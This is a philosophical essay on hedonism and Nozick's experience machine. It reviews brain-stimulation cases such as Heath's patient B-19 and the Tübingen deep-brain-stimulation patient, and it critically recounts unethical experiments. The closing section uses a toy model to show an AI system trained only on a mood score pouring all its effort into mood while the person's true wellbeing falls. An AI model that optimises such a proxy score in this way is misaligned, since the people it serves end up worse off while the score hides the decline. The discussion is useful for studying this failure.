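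Septal stimulation seems to have typically aroused patients without bringing them to orgasm. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* cites a 1964 report in which Heath described the stimulation causing sexual arousal in 54 patients, none of whom had an orgasm.

Some patients may have stimulated themselves to please Heath. Elliot Valenstein, who later ran the hypothalamus experiment with Berridge, criticised Heath's methods in a 1973 book. He told the journalist Robert Colvile he had heard from people he spoke to that many patients did not really enjoy the stimulation and gave it to themselves because they thought Heath wanted them to. This is hearsay, but Colvile (2016), in *The man who fried gay people's brains*, gives a reason to take it seriously. In 1956 Heath announced that he had found a substance in the blood of people with schizophrenia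 that could cause the symptoms in other people. A colleague, James Eaton, recalled that the people who received it behaved strangely because they realised Heath expected it. When other doctors gave them the substance, their behaviour did not change.

### Patient B-19

Heath called his best-known patient B-19. He was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy, suicidal depression and a history of drug use. He was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. One of Heath's aims was to make him heterosexual. Many psychiatrists at the time considered homosexuality a disorder, but the aim was unethical, and a man in custody would have found it hard to refuse. Accounts differ on how much pressure he faced. A local reporter suggested that Heath had offered treatment in exchange for leniency over the drug charge, while John Goethe, who worked with Heath, told Colvile that B-19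 had asked for help with his sexuality.

Heath let B-19 control the current for limited periods. In a 1972 paper that Scientific American quotes, he reported 1,200 presses on one occasion, 1,500 on another and 900 on a third. He also wrote that B-19 protested whenever someone took the device away. Retellings give other figures, such as 850 in a Gizmodo article. Over a three-hour session, 1,500 presses would be 500 an hour, which is near the bottom of the range for Olds's rats.

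Heath then tried to use the arousal that the current produced. He showed B-19 a heterosexual pornographic film, and later paid a prostitute to have sex with B-19 while the electrodes were active. Heath called the result a success and said that B-19 later had a ten-month relationship with a married woman. Goethe remembered B-19 as a man who drifted between jobs, had little interest in sex with anyone and "was not a happy camper about a lot of things".

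Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, state that B-19 reported pleasure, euphoria and relaxation from the stimulation, and that observers could see these in his behaviour. Berridge and Kringelbach are not convinced that it felt good. They point out that Heath never quoted B-19 as saying the stimulation was pleasurable or exclaiming that it felt nice. The stimulation also made him want more of it and increased his desire for sex, rather than replacing sex for him as an intense pleasure might have done.

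The lack of a direct quotation from B-19 is only weak evidence that he felt no pleasure, since Heath may have summarised what he said. But Heath's statement that B-19 reported pleasure is weaker evidence than a doctor's statement would normally be, because Heath had a theory to defend and, according to Valenstein, tended to read what he wanted into his data. Tulane holds Heath's archives and has refused researchers access, so nobody can check his summary against his notes. B-19's protests and press counts are good evidence that he strongly wanted the current, but it remains uncertain whether he also liked it.

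Heath acknowledged in print that septal stimulation mostly amplified emotions a person already had and did much less for people who were already contented. If he was right, this kind of electrode would be a poor way to make contented people happier.

Heath's group ran experiments on other patients that are just as hard to defend. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes a 1963 experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures, some labelled "rewarding" and others "aversive". The researchers gave him a lever and a button, and varied which electrode each one switched on. They had taken the design from animal experiments, where it let them control behaviour predictably. Alan Baumeister, a psychiatry professor who has studied Heath's career, told Colvile that the Tulane experiments were "dubious and precarious" even by the standards of their time.

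### Patients who said it felt good

Kringelbach and Berridge wrote in Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* (2012) that they had never come across evidence that a patient with the classic "pleasure electrodes" found them expressly pleasurable. By 2015 they were more cautious, writing that most published cases did not seem very pleasant but that some electrodes might produce real liking.

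Delgado quotes patients who enjoyed the stimulation, although his electrodes were in the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, rather than at the classic sites. A 36-year-old woman with epilepsy felt a pleasant tingling down the left side of her body and said she enjoyed it "very much". The evidence from an 11-year-old boy with severe epilepsy is better, because the team stimulated him on a fixed schedule and taped the interview. He had been silent for five minutes when they first stimulated one point on his left temporal lobe, and he immediately exclaimed that he liked it. He said he felt good after eight of the 16 stimulations of that point, and did not say so while the team was stimulating other points.

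Delgado also summarises a much larger series of 65 patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease. Their doctors tested 643 points, mostly in the front of the brain, and sorted the responses.

| Response | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, at ease, sometimes a little sleepy | 360 | 56% |
| Good mood, slight euphoria | 31 | 5% |
| Euphoria beyond normal limits | 8 | 1% |
| Sometimes pleasant, sometimes unpleasant | 38 | 6% |
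| "Orgasm", then no wish for more for a while | 3 | under 1% |
| Anxiety, sadness, fear or other distress | about 200 | 31% |

Stimulation produced intense euphoria at only about one point in 80. This fits the rat experiments, in which the spots that increase liking are tiny. A surgeon who was not looking for such a point would probably miss it and would be far more likely to cause distress. At the three "orgasm" points, the patients enjoyed the stimulation and then had had enough. People often respond to a real pleasure this way, whereas a current that produced only wanting should have made them ask for more.

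Some later patients also reported pleasure. Kringelbach and Berridge describe one of their own patients, an amputee with pain in his missing limb. Stimulating an area in his brain stem relieved the pain and also gave him deep pleasure. At the same time, a scan showed a burst of activity in a part of the cortex that closely tracks how pleasant people say something is. *What's in a "smile?"* reports that stimulation near the nucleus accumbens made a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) smile and feel euphoric during her operation. Even if the current triggered the smile only as a movement, that would not explain her euphoria.

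### Two cases of compulsion and mania

None of these patients lived with a pleasure button at home for years, as Smart's imaginary electrode operator did, but one woman came close. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes a 48-year-old with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, gives more detail. Doctors had implanted the electrode to treat severe chronic pain and had given her a stimulator that she could adjust herself. She found that the current produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she turned it up almost to full power and pressed repeatedly.

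Over the next two years she sometimes spent whole days stimulating herself. She lost interest in her husband and children and neglected to wash. The stimulation disturbed her heart rhythm several times, and she developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Eventually her family pressed her to get help. Doctors found that the current weakened and numbed the left side of her body and made her worse at verbal tasks, though better at visual and spatial ones. Portenoy concluded that people can become addicted to brain stimulation.

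Smart's assumption that his operator's hours at the switch did no harm to the rest of his life is important, and it does not hold for Portenoy's patient. A hedonist can say that her stimulator was bad for her because it deprived her of other pleasures and endangered her health, and still hold that pleasure is all that matters. Her case also doesn't settle whether repeated pressing is a sign of pleasure, since someone who presses all day for two years may enjoy it throughout or may have stopped enjoying it long before.

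Berridge and Kringelbach quote a 2003 report by Herzog and colleagues on a woman with an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease. When her doctors first switched it on, she acted as if she were in love with two neurologists and tried to hug and kiss people. She then went on clothes-buying binges. As the stimulation continued, she became tense, suspicious and hostile, and developed the delusion that her sons were conspiring to take her money.

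Her doctors might have recorded a success if they had asked about her mood only on the first day. Berridge and Kringelbach use the case to argue that intense wanting has no fixed emotional tone and can turn from eager anticipation into fear. Their reading is plausible, but the subthalamic nucleus is not a dedicated wanting circuit, and the woman might have had a manic episode, with real pleasure at first and paranoia later.

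### A cathedral and a bowling alley

Treating patients with electrical pulses from implanted electrodes is now called deep brain stimulation, or DBS. The surgeon connects the electrodes to a battery-powered stimulator under the skin of the chest, and the current usually runs continuously. Schlaepfer, Cohen and colleagues (2008), in *Deep Brain Stimulation to Reward Circuitry Alleviates Anhedonia in Refractory Major Depression*, used DBS on a 66-year-old woman and 37-year-old twin brothers whose depression had resisted drugs, psychotherapy and electroconvulsive therapy. The electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens on both sides, close to where Heath had stimulated B-19, but these patients could not control the current.

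About a minute after the current came on, one of the men said he had noticed no change. He then remarked that he was in Cologne, had never seen its cathedral and planned to go. He went the day after his operation. The woman also felt no different, but she said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had loved 12 years earlier, and that it "would be quite pleasurable."

Schlaepfer and colleagues measured euphoria with a questionnaire that researchers use to test whether drugs are addictive. It runs from 0 to 16, and all three patients scored 0 whether the current was on or off. None of them could ever tell whether the stimulator was running. The team contrasted these results with the intense reward that Heath had reported.

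Even so, the patients' average score on the Hamilton depression scale, where higher numbers mean worse depression, fell from 33.7 before treatment to 19.7 after the first week of stimulation. In later weeks, when neither the patients nor the staff rating them knew whether the current was on, the average was 24.7 after a week with it on and 29.3 after a week with it off. Two patients became so much worse with the current off that the team had to end the blind phase early. They evidently felt worse but could not tell that the stimulator was off.

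Berridge and Kringelbach see these patients as a human case of wanting without liking. The sudden plans fit that reading well. The zeros on the questionnaire are weaker evidence for it, because a scale built to detect a drug high may miss a small rise in pleasure, especially in someone who is still severely depressed. The woman also expected to enjoy bowling, and it is unknown whether the current would have made it more enjoyable. Schlaepfer and colleagues concluded from the patients' new interest in activities that DBS had eased their anhedonia, or inability to feel pleasure. But scores on the depression-scale questions closest to anhedonia did not change significantly.

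Another patient with electrodes in the accumbens clearly came to enjoy music more. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr B., who had had OCD for 46 years. After six months of stimulation and behavioural therapy, his symptoms had fallen from extremely severe to mild, and he felt so confident and calm that he called himself "Mr. B. II". He had never cared much about music, though he had preferred the Rolling Stones for decades. Then he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and played almost nothing else for years without tiring of them.

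When the batteries ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites without noticing, so the current seems to have sustained the new taste. It may have increased his pleasure in music directly, much as levodopa did for the healthy volunteers in Ferreri's experiment. Or it may have worked through his new self-confidence, since the songs made him feel like the hero of a film. In either case, he enjoyed hearing the music as well as wanting to hear it, so it is hard to argue that accumbens stimulation affects only wanting.

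### Asking to be a little happier

The clearest record of how good feeling changes with the current comes from Tübingen in Germany. A 33-year-old man with severe OCD and anxiety already had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, and they had helped. He came to the hospital because his stimulator needed a new battery. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts, asking him at each one to rate his wellbeing and anxiety from 1 to 10. Synofzik published the case in 2012 with two colleagues, one of whom was Schlaepfer. These are the results as Nautilus reports them:

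| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | Little effect |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | Some improvement |
| 3 | about normal | about normal | The setting they agreed on |
| 4 | 10 | none | "Like being high on drugs" |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 | Ecstasy almost out of control |

This is the first patient in this section quoted as describing intense good feeling from an electrode in the reward system. Some of it may have been relief, because his anxiety disappeared at 4 volts, when his happiness reached the top of the scale. But at 5 volts he still felt "fantastic" although his anxiety was almost as bad as at 1 volt, so relief can't be the whole explanation. Expectation could also have played a part, since he and Synofzik were adjusting the settings together.

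Schlaepfer's depressed patients also received 4 volts in the accumbens but reported no euphoria. A small difference in electrode position or the difference between the illnesses might explain this, but there were too few patients to tell.

The next day, before going home, the man asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up after all. He felt fine, but thought he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people should leave room for their moods to vary, so that they can experience good events as good. The patient gave in and agreed to come back for check-ups, but soon stopped coming.

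Synofzik and his colleagues objected to raising someone's happiness with an electrode because nobody had shown that it benefits the patient and because it is expensive, at $20,000 for the equipment and another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care. They did not consider it wrong in itself. They also compared the stimulator to a pacemaker, whose settings patients do not choose. Frank replied that everyone is an expert on their own mood, whereas few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat. A hedonist could accept much of what Synofzik said, since constant rapture might dull later pleasures or lead to mania. If it did neither, the hedonist would have to say that 4 volts was better for this man than 3.

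Damiaan Denys, one of the psychiatrists who reported on Mr B., told a Dutch newspaper about a harder case, a young woman he had treated for OCD. At one setting she suddenly felt very happy, although her compulsions were no better, and she asked him to leave the stimulator as it was. Denys told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched it off. Unlike the Tübingen patient, whose happiness had come with relief from his illness, she was asking only for engineered pleasure. A hedonist would value that happiness as much as if she had also recovered, though she might have been happier still without the compulsions.

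Both of these patients made their requests while the current was affecting their mood, so it is unclear whether their approval should count. The Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues described a man with Parkinson's disease who decided with the current off. He could think clearly but hardly move without stimulation, which restored his movement but made him manic. He chose stimulation for the mobility, and may have accepted the mania only as a side effect.

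### Removing pain or restoring pleasure

The American neurologist Helen Mayberg told Frank that it was not her job to make people happy, which is almost what Denys had told his patient. She says she lifts patients from minus 10 to 0, and the rest is up to them. In 2005 she and the surgeon Andres Lozano published the first study of DBS for severe depression. They stimulated area 25, a small region of the cortex that seems to be overactive in depressed people and becomes active in anyone who thinks of something sad.

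Their first patient, a former nurse, had her operation in May 2003. The team told her to expect nothing in particular and to report whatever she noticed. The first electrode contact had no effect, even at 9 volts. At the next contact, half a millimetre higher, 6 volts gave her a sudden feeling of great calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring after a long winter. The feeling vanished as soon as the team turned off the current. The lasting improvement in such patients came gradually, over months, and Mayberg says it had nothing to do with euphoria.

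Mayberg thinks depression is an active process of mental pain, so treatment should stop the pain and not "inject positive". One of her patients, who had once had a drinking problem, went home and waited for the electrodes to make her feel intoxicated. Mayberg had to explain that they wouldn't, and that the patient would have to fill her life herself. Mayberg predicts that people whose reward system is stimulated will demand more and more current.

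Schlaepfer thinks the central symptom of depression is the loss of pleasure. When he was a student reciting the nine textbook symptoms to a senior psychiatrist, the psychiatrist interrupted to say that there was only one. If you ask patients what gives them pleasure, the psychiatrist said, they will say nothing does. On this view, desire and enjoyment drive everything else a person does, so treatment should restore them first. Schlaepfer's group later stimulated patients' medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres in the reward system. He says none of these patients became even mildly manic, and that too much current only made them feel as if they had drunk too much coffee.

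The cases give each view some support. The Tübingen patient asked for more current, and Portenoy's patient turned her stimulator up almost to its maximum. But Schlaepfer's first three patients could not tell when the stimulation was on. Mayberg's first patient is hard to classify, because a sudden sense of calm and lightness could be the end of a pain, a pleasure, or both.

Trial results are mixed. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Roet, Boonstra and colleagues, 2020) reviews them target by target. In most of these trials, a patient "responded" if their Hamilton score fell by more than half. Both approaches looked promising when patients knew they were receiving stimulation. Four of Mayberg's first six patients had responded after six months. Half of ten patients with accumbens electrodes responded in one follow-up study, and six of seven with electrodes in the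 medial forebrain bundle responded within a week.

Comparisons with sham stimulation, in which patients have the electrodes but receive no current, were mostly disappointing. The largest trial of Mayberg's target used a looser standard for response, a fall of at least 40% on another depression scale. After six months, 20% of patients receiving current had responded, compared with 17% of those receiving none, and the trial ended early. A trial with 30 patients tested a target in the reward system that includes the ventral striatum and also found no significant difference after 16 weeks.

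A 2016 trial by Bergfeld and colleagues had a better result. They spent up to a year adjusting the current for 25 patients who had electrodes in a bundle of fibres near the accumbens. Ten patients responded, and 16 of the 25 then had periods of real and sham stimulation. Their average Hamilton score was 23.1 with sham and 13.6 with real current, which still indicates mild to moderate depression. Nine of the 16 had already responded, so the result is good evidence that the current helped these patients, but not that it would help most people with severe depression.

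These trials can't settle the disagreement between Mayberg and Schlaepfer, because a total depression score combines sadness, sleep, guilt, loss of interest and other symptoms. A patient whose pain has eased can get the same score as one who has begun to enjoy things. Mayberg and Schlaepfer may also be describing different patients. Mayberg accepts that people with anhedonia might gain a lot from an electrode in the reward system, but she would not call their condition depression if they felt no mental pain. Roet and colleagues suggest choosing the target to suit each patient's symptoms, and repeatedly asking patients how they feel during their daily lives. The answers could show whether a patient who suddenly wants to see a cathedral also enjoys the visit.

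## What attitudes can show about what is good for people

Survey answers and patients' requests both express attitudes, in that people say what they would refuse, accept or like more of. Hedonism is a claim about what is good for people, so critics who use the refusals against it need an argument that connects the two. The usual one has four steps:

1. Most people refuse the experience machine.
2. They refuse because contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
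3. The best explanation of this is that contact with reality is good for people.
4. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for anyone in itself, so hedonism is false.

The surveys support the first step well. Hedonists mostly dispute the second and third.

### From caring about something to its being good

Some philosophers have treated the argument as a proof that reality is good for people, because most reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure. Buscicchi objects that something isn't necessarily worth valuing just because most people value it. Most people want to be rich, for example, but it doesn't follow that someone who is content without money is making a mistake.

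Silverstein thinks in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) that the proof looks convincing because "matters" has two meanings. If a woman says it matters to her whether it rains today, she means that she has hopes that depend on the weather. If she says that philosophy is all that matters in life, she may mean that a life without it goes badly. The refusals show that reality matters to people in the first sense, but a critic of hedonism has to show that it matters in the second.

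A critic could reply that people want money only for what it buys, whereas they want reality for its own sake. Silverstein answers with an imaginary world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes enormously addictive. Nearly everyone craves them and neglects everything else, though smoking gives no enjoyment. People want the next cigarette for its own sake, and they turn down a proven cure. Few of us would conclude that smoking makes their lives go well. The cocaine users who kept pressing a button they considered worthless behaved somewhat like these smokers, although Silverstein calls the imaginary world quite unlike our own.

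The best-explanation form of the argument still works despite this example, because it does not depend on people always being right about what is good for them. If nine guests in ten say that a room is cold, the best explanation is usually that the room is cold, unless we learn that they have just come out of a sauna. Similarly, a hedonist who wants to dismiss the refusals has to explain what misled people.

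Bramble denies that Nozick argued from people's desires. Nozick wrote that the connection to actuality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. According to Bramble, Nozick asked whether readers would plug in only to prompt the judgment that plugging in would not be best for them. This reading makes some objections less damaging, because a man who refuses to plug in because he dreads having wires in his skull may still judge, correctly, that life on the machine would not be best for him. But Bramble accepts that the dread could distort this judgment.

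### Other reasons for refusing

People sometimes choose what they know is worse for them. In *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, Hawkins (2016) says she would refuse the experience machine because she would never find out what happens to the people she loves. A promise that they would be all right would not be enough, since part of loving people is wanting to see how their lives turn out. Hawkins is not a hedonist and suspects that this knowledge is good for her, but she would want it even if it were not. Such a refusal is compatible with hedonism because it shows what someone wants, which may not be what would benefit her.

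Moral judgment may also influence the answers. Nozick tried to prevent this by letting everyone else plug in too, but de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *O dwóch zarzutach przeciw hedonizmowi* ("On two objections to hedonism"), doubts that he succeeded. She argues that in a world where machines satisfy every need, nobody has to save for old age, defend human rights or fight poverty. We can understand this and still feel that it would be wrong to give up such aims. The feeling may persist even when we compare two lives with the same experiences, because only the person outside the machine contributes anything to the world.

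Silverstein adds that a life in a tank may seem ugly or unworthy of a human being. These reactions would remain even if everyone could plug in. The philosopher James Griffin insisted that he preferred reality because it would make a better life for him, not a nobler or more beautiful one. Silverstein doubts that anyone can be so sure which standard they are applying.

Kneer and Haybron's participants, however, mostly ignored morality when they judged how well a slave owner was doing. People can probably do the same when asked what would be best for a stranger, as they were in Rowland's study. Moral judgment is therefore unlikely to explain most of Rowland's results, though it could explain more of the answers to Nozick's broader question, "Would you plug in?" Kneer and Haybron did not test whether people can also ignore the feeling that a life is ugly or unworthy.

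Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, argues that telling readers to ignore a worry may not stop it from influencing them. A writer has to describe the details that would make the worry irrelevant, and the machine may then seem less repellent. Weijers's results are consistent with this. When he described a reliable machine and asked people to imagine they had already tried it, fewer refused, though a majority still did.

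Even people who refuse for the sake of their own wellbeing may not be trying to keep reality itself. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp imagines a machine that connects everyone to one virtual world, which is as independent of their wishes as the real one. People make choices and form friendships there, and climbing the virtual Kilimanjaro takes as much planning and skill as climbing the real one. If this life seems about as good as ours, then people refuse Nozick's tank because it lacks friendship and achievement, which need not take place in the physical world. A commenter on Crisp's post suggested that truth is what matters, and that a virtual world could offer a good life to people who could tell they were in it.

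Crisp concludes that the experience machine has been a distraction. But his example only changes which good the machine leaves out, and that does not save hedonism. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they would lose their friends, and friendship is good for them apart from its pleasures, hedonism is still false.

The philosopher Fred Feldman suggested a compromise, on which pleasure taken in something true adds more to wellbeing than the same pleasure taken in something false. This would explain why the machine is a poor choice. However, it means that an experience's value no longer depends only on how pleasant it is and how long it lasts, so the view is no longer hedonism in the sense used here.

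### Whether past pleasure explains the refusals

Silverstein's more ambitious reply accepts that people want reality for its own sake and tries to explain why. He uses a theory by the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, in which desires grow stronger when acting on them brings happiness and weaker when it brings unhappiness. A student may take up philosophy because she enjoys it and gradually come to want it for its own sake. She would then continue for some time even if the enjoyment stopped.

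He combines this with the "paradox of hedonism", described by the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. People who pursue only their own pleasure tend to get less of it than people who care about other things. Experience therefore weakens the desire for pleasure alone and strengthens desires for friendship and independence. Since deception usually ends in suffering, people also learn to avoid it. In Nozick's machine, deception is painless and pursuing happiness directly works, but people still answer the question using habits formed in ordinary life. So Silverstein would expect them to refuse the machine even if happiness were the only thing good for them.

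Crisp offers an evolutionary explanation, which Bramble quotes. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who cared about accomplishment made better hunters and gained more food and status. Crisp's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends that hedonists accept that the machine conflicts strongly with common sense, but argue that common sense is worth keeping for hedonistic reasons, because someone who thinks that reading or playing games is worthwhile in itself will probably get more pleasure from it.

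Buscicchi objects that Silverstein's reply depends on psychological hedonism, the view that people pursue only pleasure, and that the refusals count against that view. This mostly misses Silverstein's point, because he agrees that people come to want other things for their own sake and uses pleasure only to explain how they acquired those desires. Buscicchi is more convincing when he asks for evidence. He accepts that a wish to avoid immediate distress may influence answers about the machine, just as it keeps some people away from the dentist, but says that calling this influence decisive would be speculative.

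Silverstein also makes the bolder claim that all our desires can be traced to happiness, and that the best explanation of this is that happiness alone is good for us. The research on wanting and liking counts against this claim, because pleasure does not seem to explain why rats sought out a painful rod or why some Parkinson's patients developed urges to gamble. Silverstein says his argument needs happiness to explain only a large part of our desires, but every exception makes the bolder claim less plausible. These exceptions all involve interference with the brain, however, so his account could still be right about an ordinary wish to stay in touch with reality.

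Even if all desires began with pleasure, hedonism would not follow. A girl whose parents give her sweets for practising the piano may grow to love music, but that doesn't show that only the sweets were good for her. To discredit people's refusals to enter an experience machine as evidence, a hedonist has to show that people would want reality whether or not it was good for them in itself. Silverstein and Crisp give some reason to think they would, because deception has usually harmed people in other ways. If they are right, the refusals are weaker evidence for the value of reality, but still not evidence against it.

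Bramble asks three further questions about these explanations:

- How does someone's desire for reality in their own life lead them to judge that reality is good for other people?
- Which judgments about wellbeing can we still trust, if so many come from conditioning or evolution?
- Why does Bramble himself find it obvious that plugging in would not be best, when he doubts that he has any desire for reality for its own sake?

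The last question is the easiest to answer, since people can be wrong about their own desires. The second is harder, because hedonists rely on the judgment that pleasure is good, and evolution presumably also explains why we pursue pleasure.

Hedonists can reply that we know the value of pleasure more directly. *Doing Our Best For Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek, 2016) adopts Sidgwick's definition of pleasure as a feeling that intelligent beings, while having it, at least implicitly recognise as desirable. No one can recognise contact with reality in this way, because life in the machine feels just as real. Such direct recognition is a good reason to trust the judgment that pleasure is good, but it does not show that nothing else is. A critic can also object that evolution might have produced a misleading sense that a feeling is desirable.

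### What the electrodes add

Patients with electrodes actually experienced engineered stimulation, but they are not a better test of hedonism than surveys, because most of them never reported great pleasure. If the current mainly made B-19 want more current, hedonists need not say that it improved his life, and his sad story is no objection to their theory. The Tübingen patient did report intense pleasure, but only while his neurologist was testing settings in the hospital, so nobody saw how his life would have gone at 4 volts.

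Longer observation would have shown how he felt and behaved, but not whether a life of contentment produced by electrical stimulation is a good one. Smart asked readers to make that judgment about his imaginary operator.

The electrode cases do, however, undermine using choice to measure pleasure, since B-19 may have wanted to press the button more than he enjoyed pressing it. The cases also raise the same problem as Parfit's addictive drug for desire theorists who count each satisfied urge as a benefit. Some try to avoid this problem by considering instead the desires a person would have if fully informed.

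This gives us little reason to dismiss people's refusals to plug into Nozick's experience machine. A student who considers the question and writes down a reason for refusing may be biased or confused, but nobody has altered her brain to make reality attractive to her.

### Approval before, during and after

People's attitudes to engineered pleasure also depend on when they are asked. Most people choose not to enter the machine, but about half of De Brigard's students chose to stay in when they imagined already being inside and were told nothing about their life outside. The Tübingen patient wanted more current after feeling its effects.

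De Lazari-Radek quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene's version of the experience machine, in which you are already connected. You wake in a white room in 2659, and a woman in a white coat explains that the life you know is a machine programme you chose about 40 years ago. Her company wakes its clients every ten years to check that they are satisfied. You have already approved three times, and if you approve again you will forget this conversation and return to the friends and projects you know.

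Greene's client has therefore agreed both before entering and at every break, unlike the people in De Brigard's story, whose brains went into the machine by mistake. But the client knows nothing about the life he would return to, and Nozick's reader knows the machine only from a description. Both are like a monk in Crisp's encyclopedia entry who has lived in a monastery since early childhood. The monk is offered work outside as a cook or gardener but stays because he doesn't know what either life would be like, so his choice tells us little about which life would be best for him.

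The philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking "competent judges" who had experienced both. Nozick's machine makes this difficult, because the person inside does not remember entering it. She can't approve of the machine while she is in it, since she doesn't know it exists. If she is happy with her life, she is approving of the novel she thinks she is writing and the friends she thinks she has.

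The Tübingen patient could remember and compare several settings, so he was closer to a competent judge. If his neurologist had asked him at 1 volt to choose a setting for the next month, he would have been choosing while anxious and unhappy, without knowing how 4 volts felt. Choosing 4 volts then would have been good evidence that he wanted relief, but not that he would be better off at that setting.

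At 4 volts he gave his happiness the highest possible rating. On Sidgwick's definition, the person having a feeling is well placed to say whether it is desirable, so his rating was good evidence about the feeling itself. He could also recognise an excess, since he called 5 volts "a bit too much". But liking a feeling for a few minutes is different from judging that it would be good to have it for weeks, and the current may have affected that judgment.

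The next day, he asked to be a "little happier". This was probably his best-informed answer, because he could compare his usual setting with his memory of the stronger ones. But the stimulator was still affecting his mood, and remembering the high may have made him crave it. Turning the current off would not have made him a neutral judge either, because his anxiety would probably have returned.

Mr B., the Johnny Cash fan, shows another problem with asking people afterwards. When his stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old music without noticing. Someone who asked him then whether he missed Cash might have concluded that the stimulation had given him nothing of value, although he had greatly enjoyed Cash's music while the stimulator was on.

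No single moment is always the right time to ask someone, so it makes sense to check whether their answers at different times agree. If the Tübingen patient had lived at 4 volts for a month, returned to 3 volts for another month and still asked for 4, his approval would have been much stronger evidence that the higher setting was good for him. We would also want to know whether his work and relationships had suffered, since he might not have noticed.

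### Attitudes as limits on what others may do

A person's attitudes can also limit what others may do to them, even for their own good. Suppose a woman refuses an operation because she is afraid of hospitals, and her surgeon correctly believes that the operation would make her life better. Her fear makes her refusal poor evidence about her wellbeing, but the surgeon still may not operate against her will.

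A benefactor with excellent judgment would also need such limits. In a blog post drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Sanchez points out that what it is rational for someone to pursue may differ from what promotes their wellbeing. A god who loved you might therefore do things for you that you would not choose for yourself, even if you were fully informed.

The hedonists' replies to Nozick address only whether people's attitudes are evidence of what is good for them. Even if status quo bias, moral feeling and past pleasure together explained every refusal, nobody would gain the right to plug in people who had refused. Bramble imagines someone being connected to the machine in their sleep and judges that this would not be best for them. It is hard to tell whether his judgment is about the sleeper's wellbeing or about the wrong of not asking. That wrong is reason enough not to connect the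 sleeper, even if they would have a better life.

This limit is compatible with hedonism because hedonism is a theory of what is good for a person, not of what others may do. A hedonist can believe that the machine would be best for her brother and also that she must not force him into it.

Hedonistic utilitarians are in a harder position, because they think the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure for everyone. Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept that knowingly choosing the sorbet you like less is slightly wrong if nobody else gains. But they suggest that people may be happier overall if they can make some choices without criticism. Utilitarians can similarly defend a rule against forced pleasure, because without it people would live in fear of being forced and those in charge would make mistakes.

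But that defence depends on the consequences. Singer and de Lazari-Radek also defend Sidgwick's "esoteric morality", which allows people in rare cases to break a generally good rule if they keep it secret. A utilitarian who accepts this could approve of plugging in the sleeper if the machine were certain to work and nobody would ever find out. People who think consent matters in itself can still rule this out.

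Consent has this authority only if the person gives it freely and understands the choice. B-19's agreement counts for much less because he was in police custody.

### The minority who would accept

A minority of both students and philosophers would enter Nozick's experience machine, and most desire theorists would have to say that these people would be better off inside. Bramble disagrees, writing that when someone says they would welcome the machine, we tend to feel that they are making a mistake rather than choosing what is best for them. But most people who feel this way would refuse the machine themselves, so their reaction adds little evidence beyond their refusals. Some of the minority may also have reasons to enter that the majority lack. Buscicchi thinks it would be reasonable for someone with chronic pain or depression to want to enter.

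If people's attitudes limit what others may do to them, the majority who refuse to enter the machine can refuse only for themselves. Their refusals are no reason to keep out a willing, well-informed adult. Stopping someone from entering would require a different reason, such as that he has children who depend on him or that he doesn't understand what he would lose.

The surgeon must not operate on a woman who refuses, but does not have to operate on everyone who asks. Similarly, the Tübingen patient's neurologist could decline to turn up the current because nobody had shown that a higher setting was safe or beneficial. He owed his patient an explanation, which he gave, and a willingness to reconsider. If a trial at 4 volts had gone well and the patient still wanted that setting, most people's unwillingness to live that way would not have been a reason to refuse him.

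## How optimising a measure of wellbeing can leave only good feeling

The neurologist in Tübingen refused to leave his patient's stimulator at 4 volts, although the patient had rated his happiness at that setting 10 out of 10. A system designed only to maximise that rating would have kept the stimulator at 4 volts. Companies that build AI assistants have a similar problem. They train the assistants on scores, and many of the easily collected scores measure how people feel about a conversation, not how their lives are going.

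### Ten units of effort

Suppose an AI system has ten units of effort to spend on a woman's life, and can divide them between her mood, her relationships and her ability to do things. If m, r and a are the units it spends on each, then m + r + a = 10. Let the true value of the result be

V = √m + √r + √a

Because of the square roots, each extra unit does less good than the one before, so the first unit of effort on her friendships helps more than the ninth. An even split of 3.33 units per part gives the highest possible value, about 5.5. If the developers score the system on mood alone, it will spend all ten units on mood, because spending a unit on anything else would lower its score. The value then falls to √10, or about 3.2.

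The table shows what happens in between, with the remaining units divided equally between relationships and ability.

| Units spent on mood | Mood score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| 3.33 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

If the system starts by neglecting mood, aiming at mood does good for a while. After 3.33 units, the value falls while the score keeps rising, so someone who watched only the score would never notice the decline. The value falls slowly at first, by only 0.2 between 3.33 and 6 units, but the last unit lowers it by more than 1.

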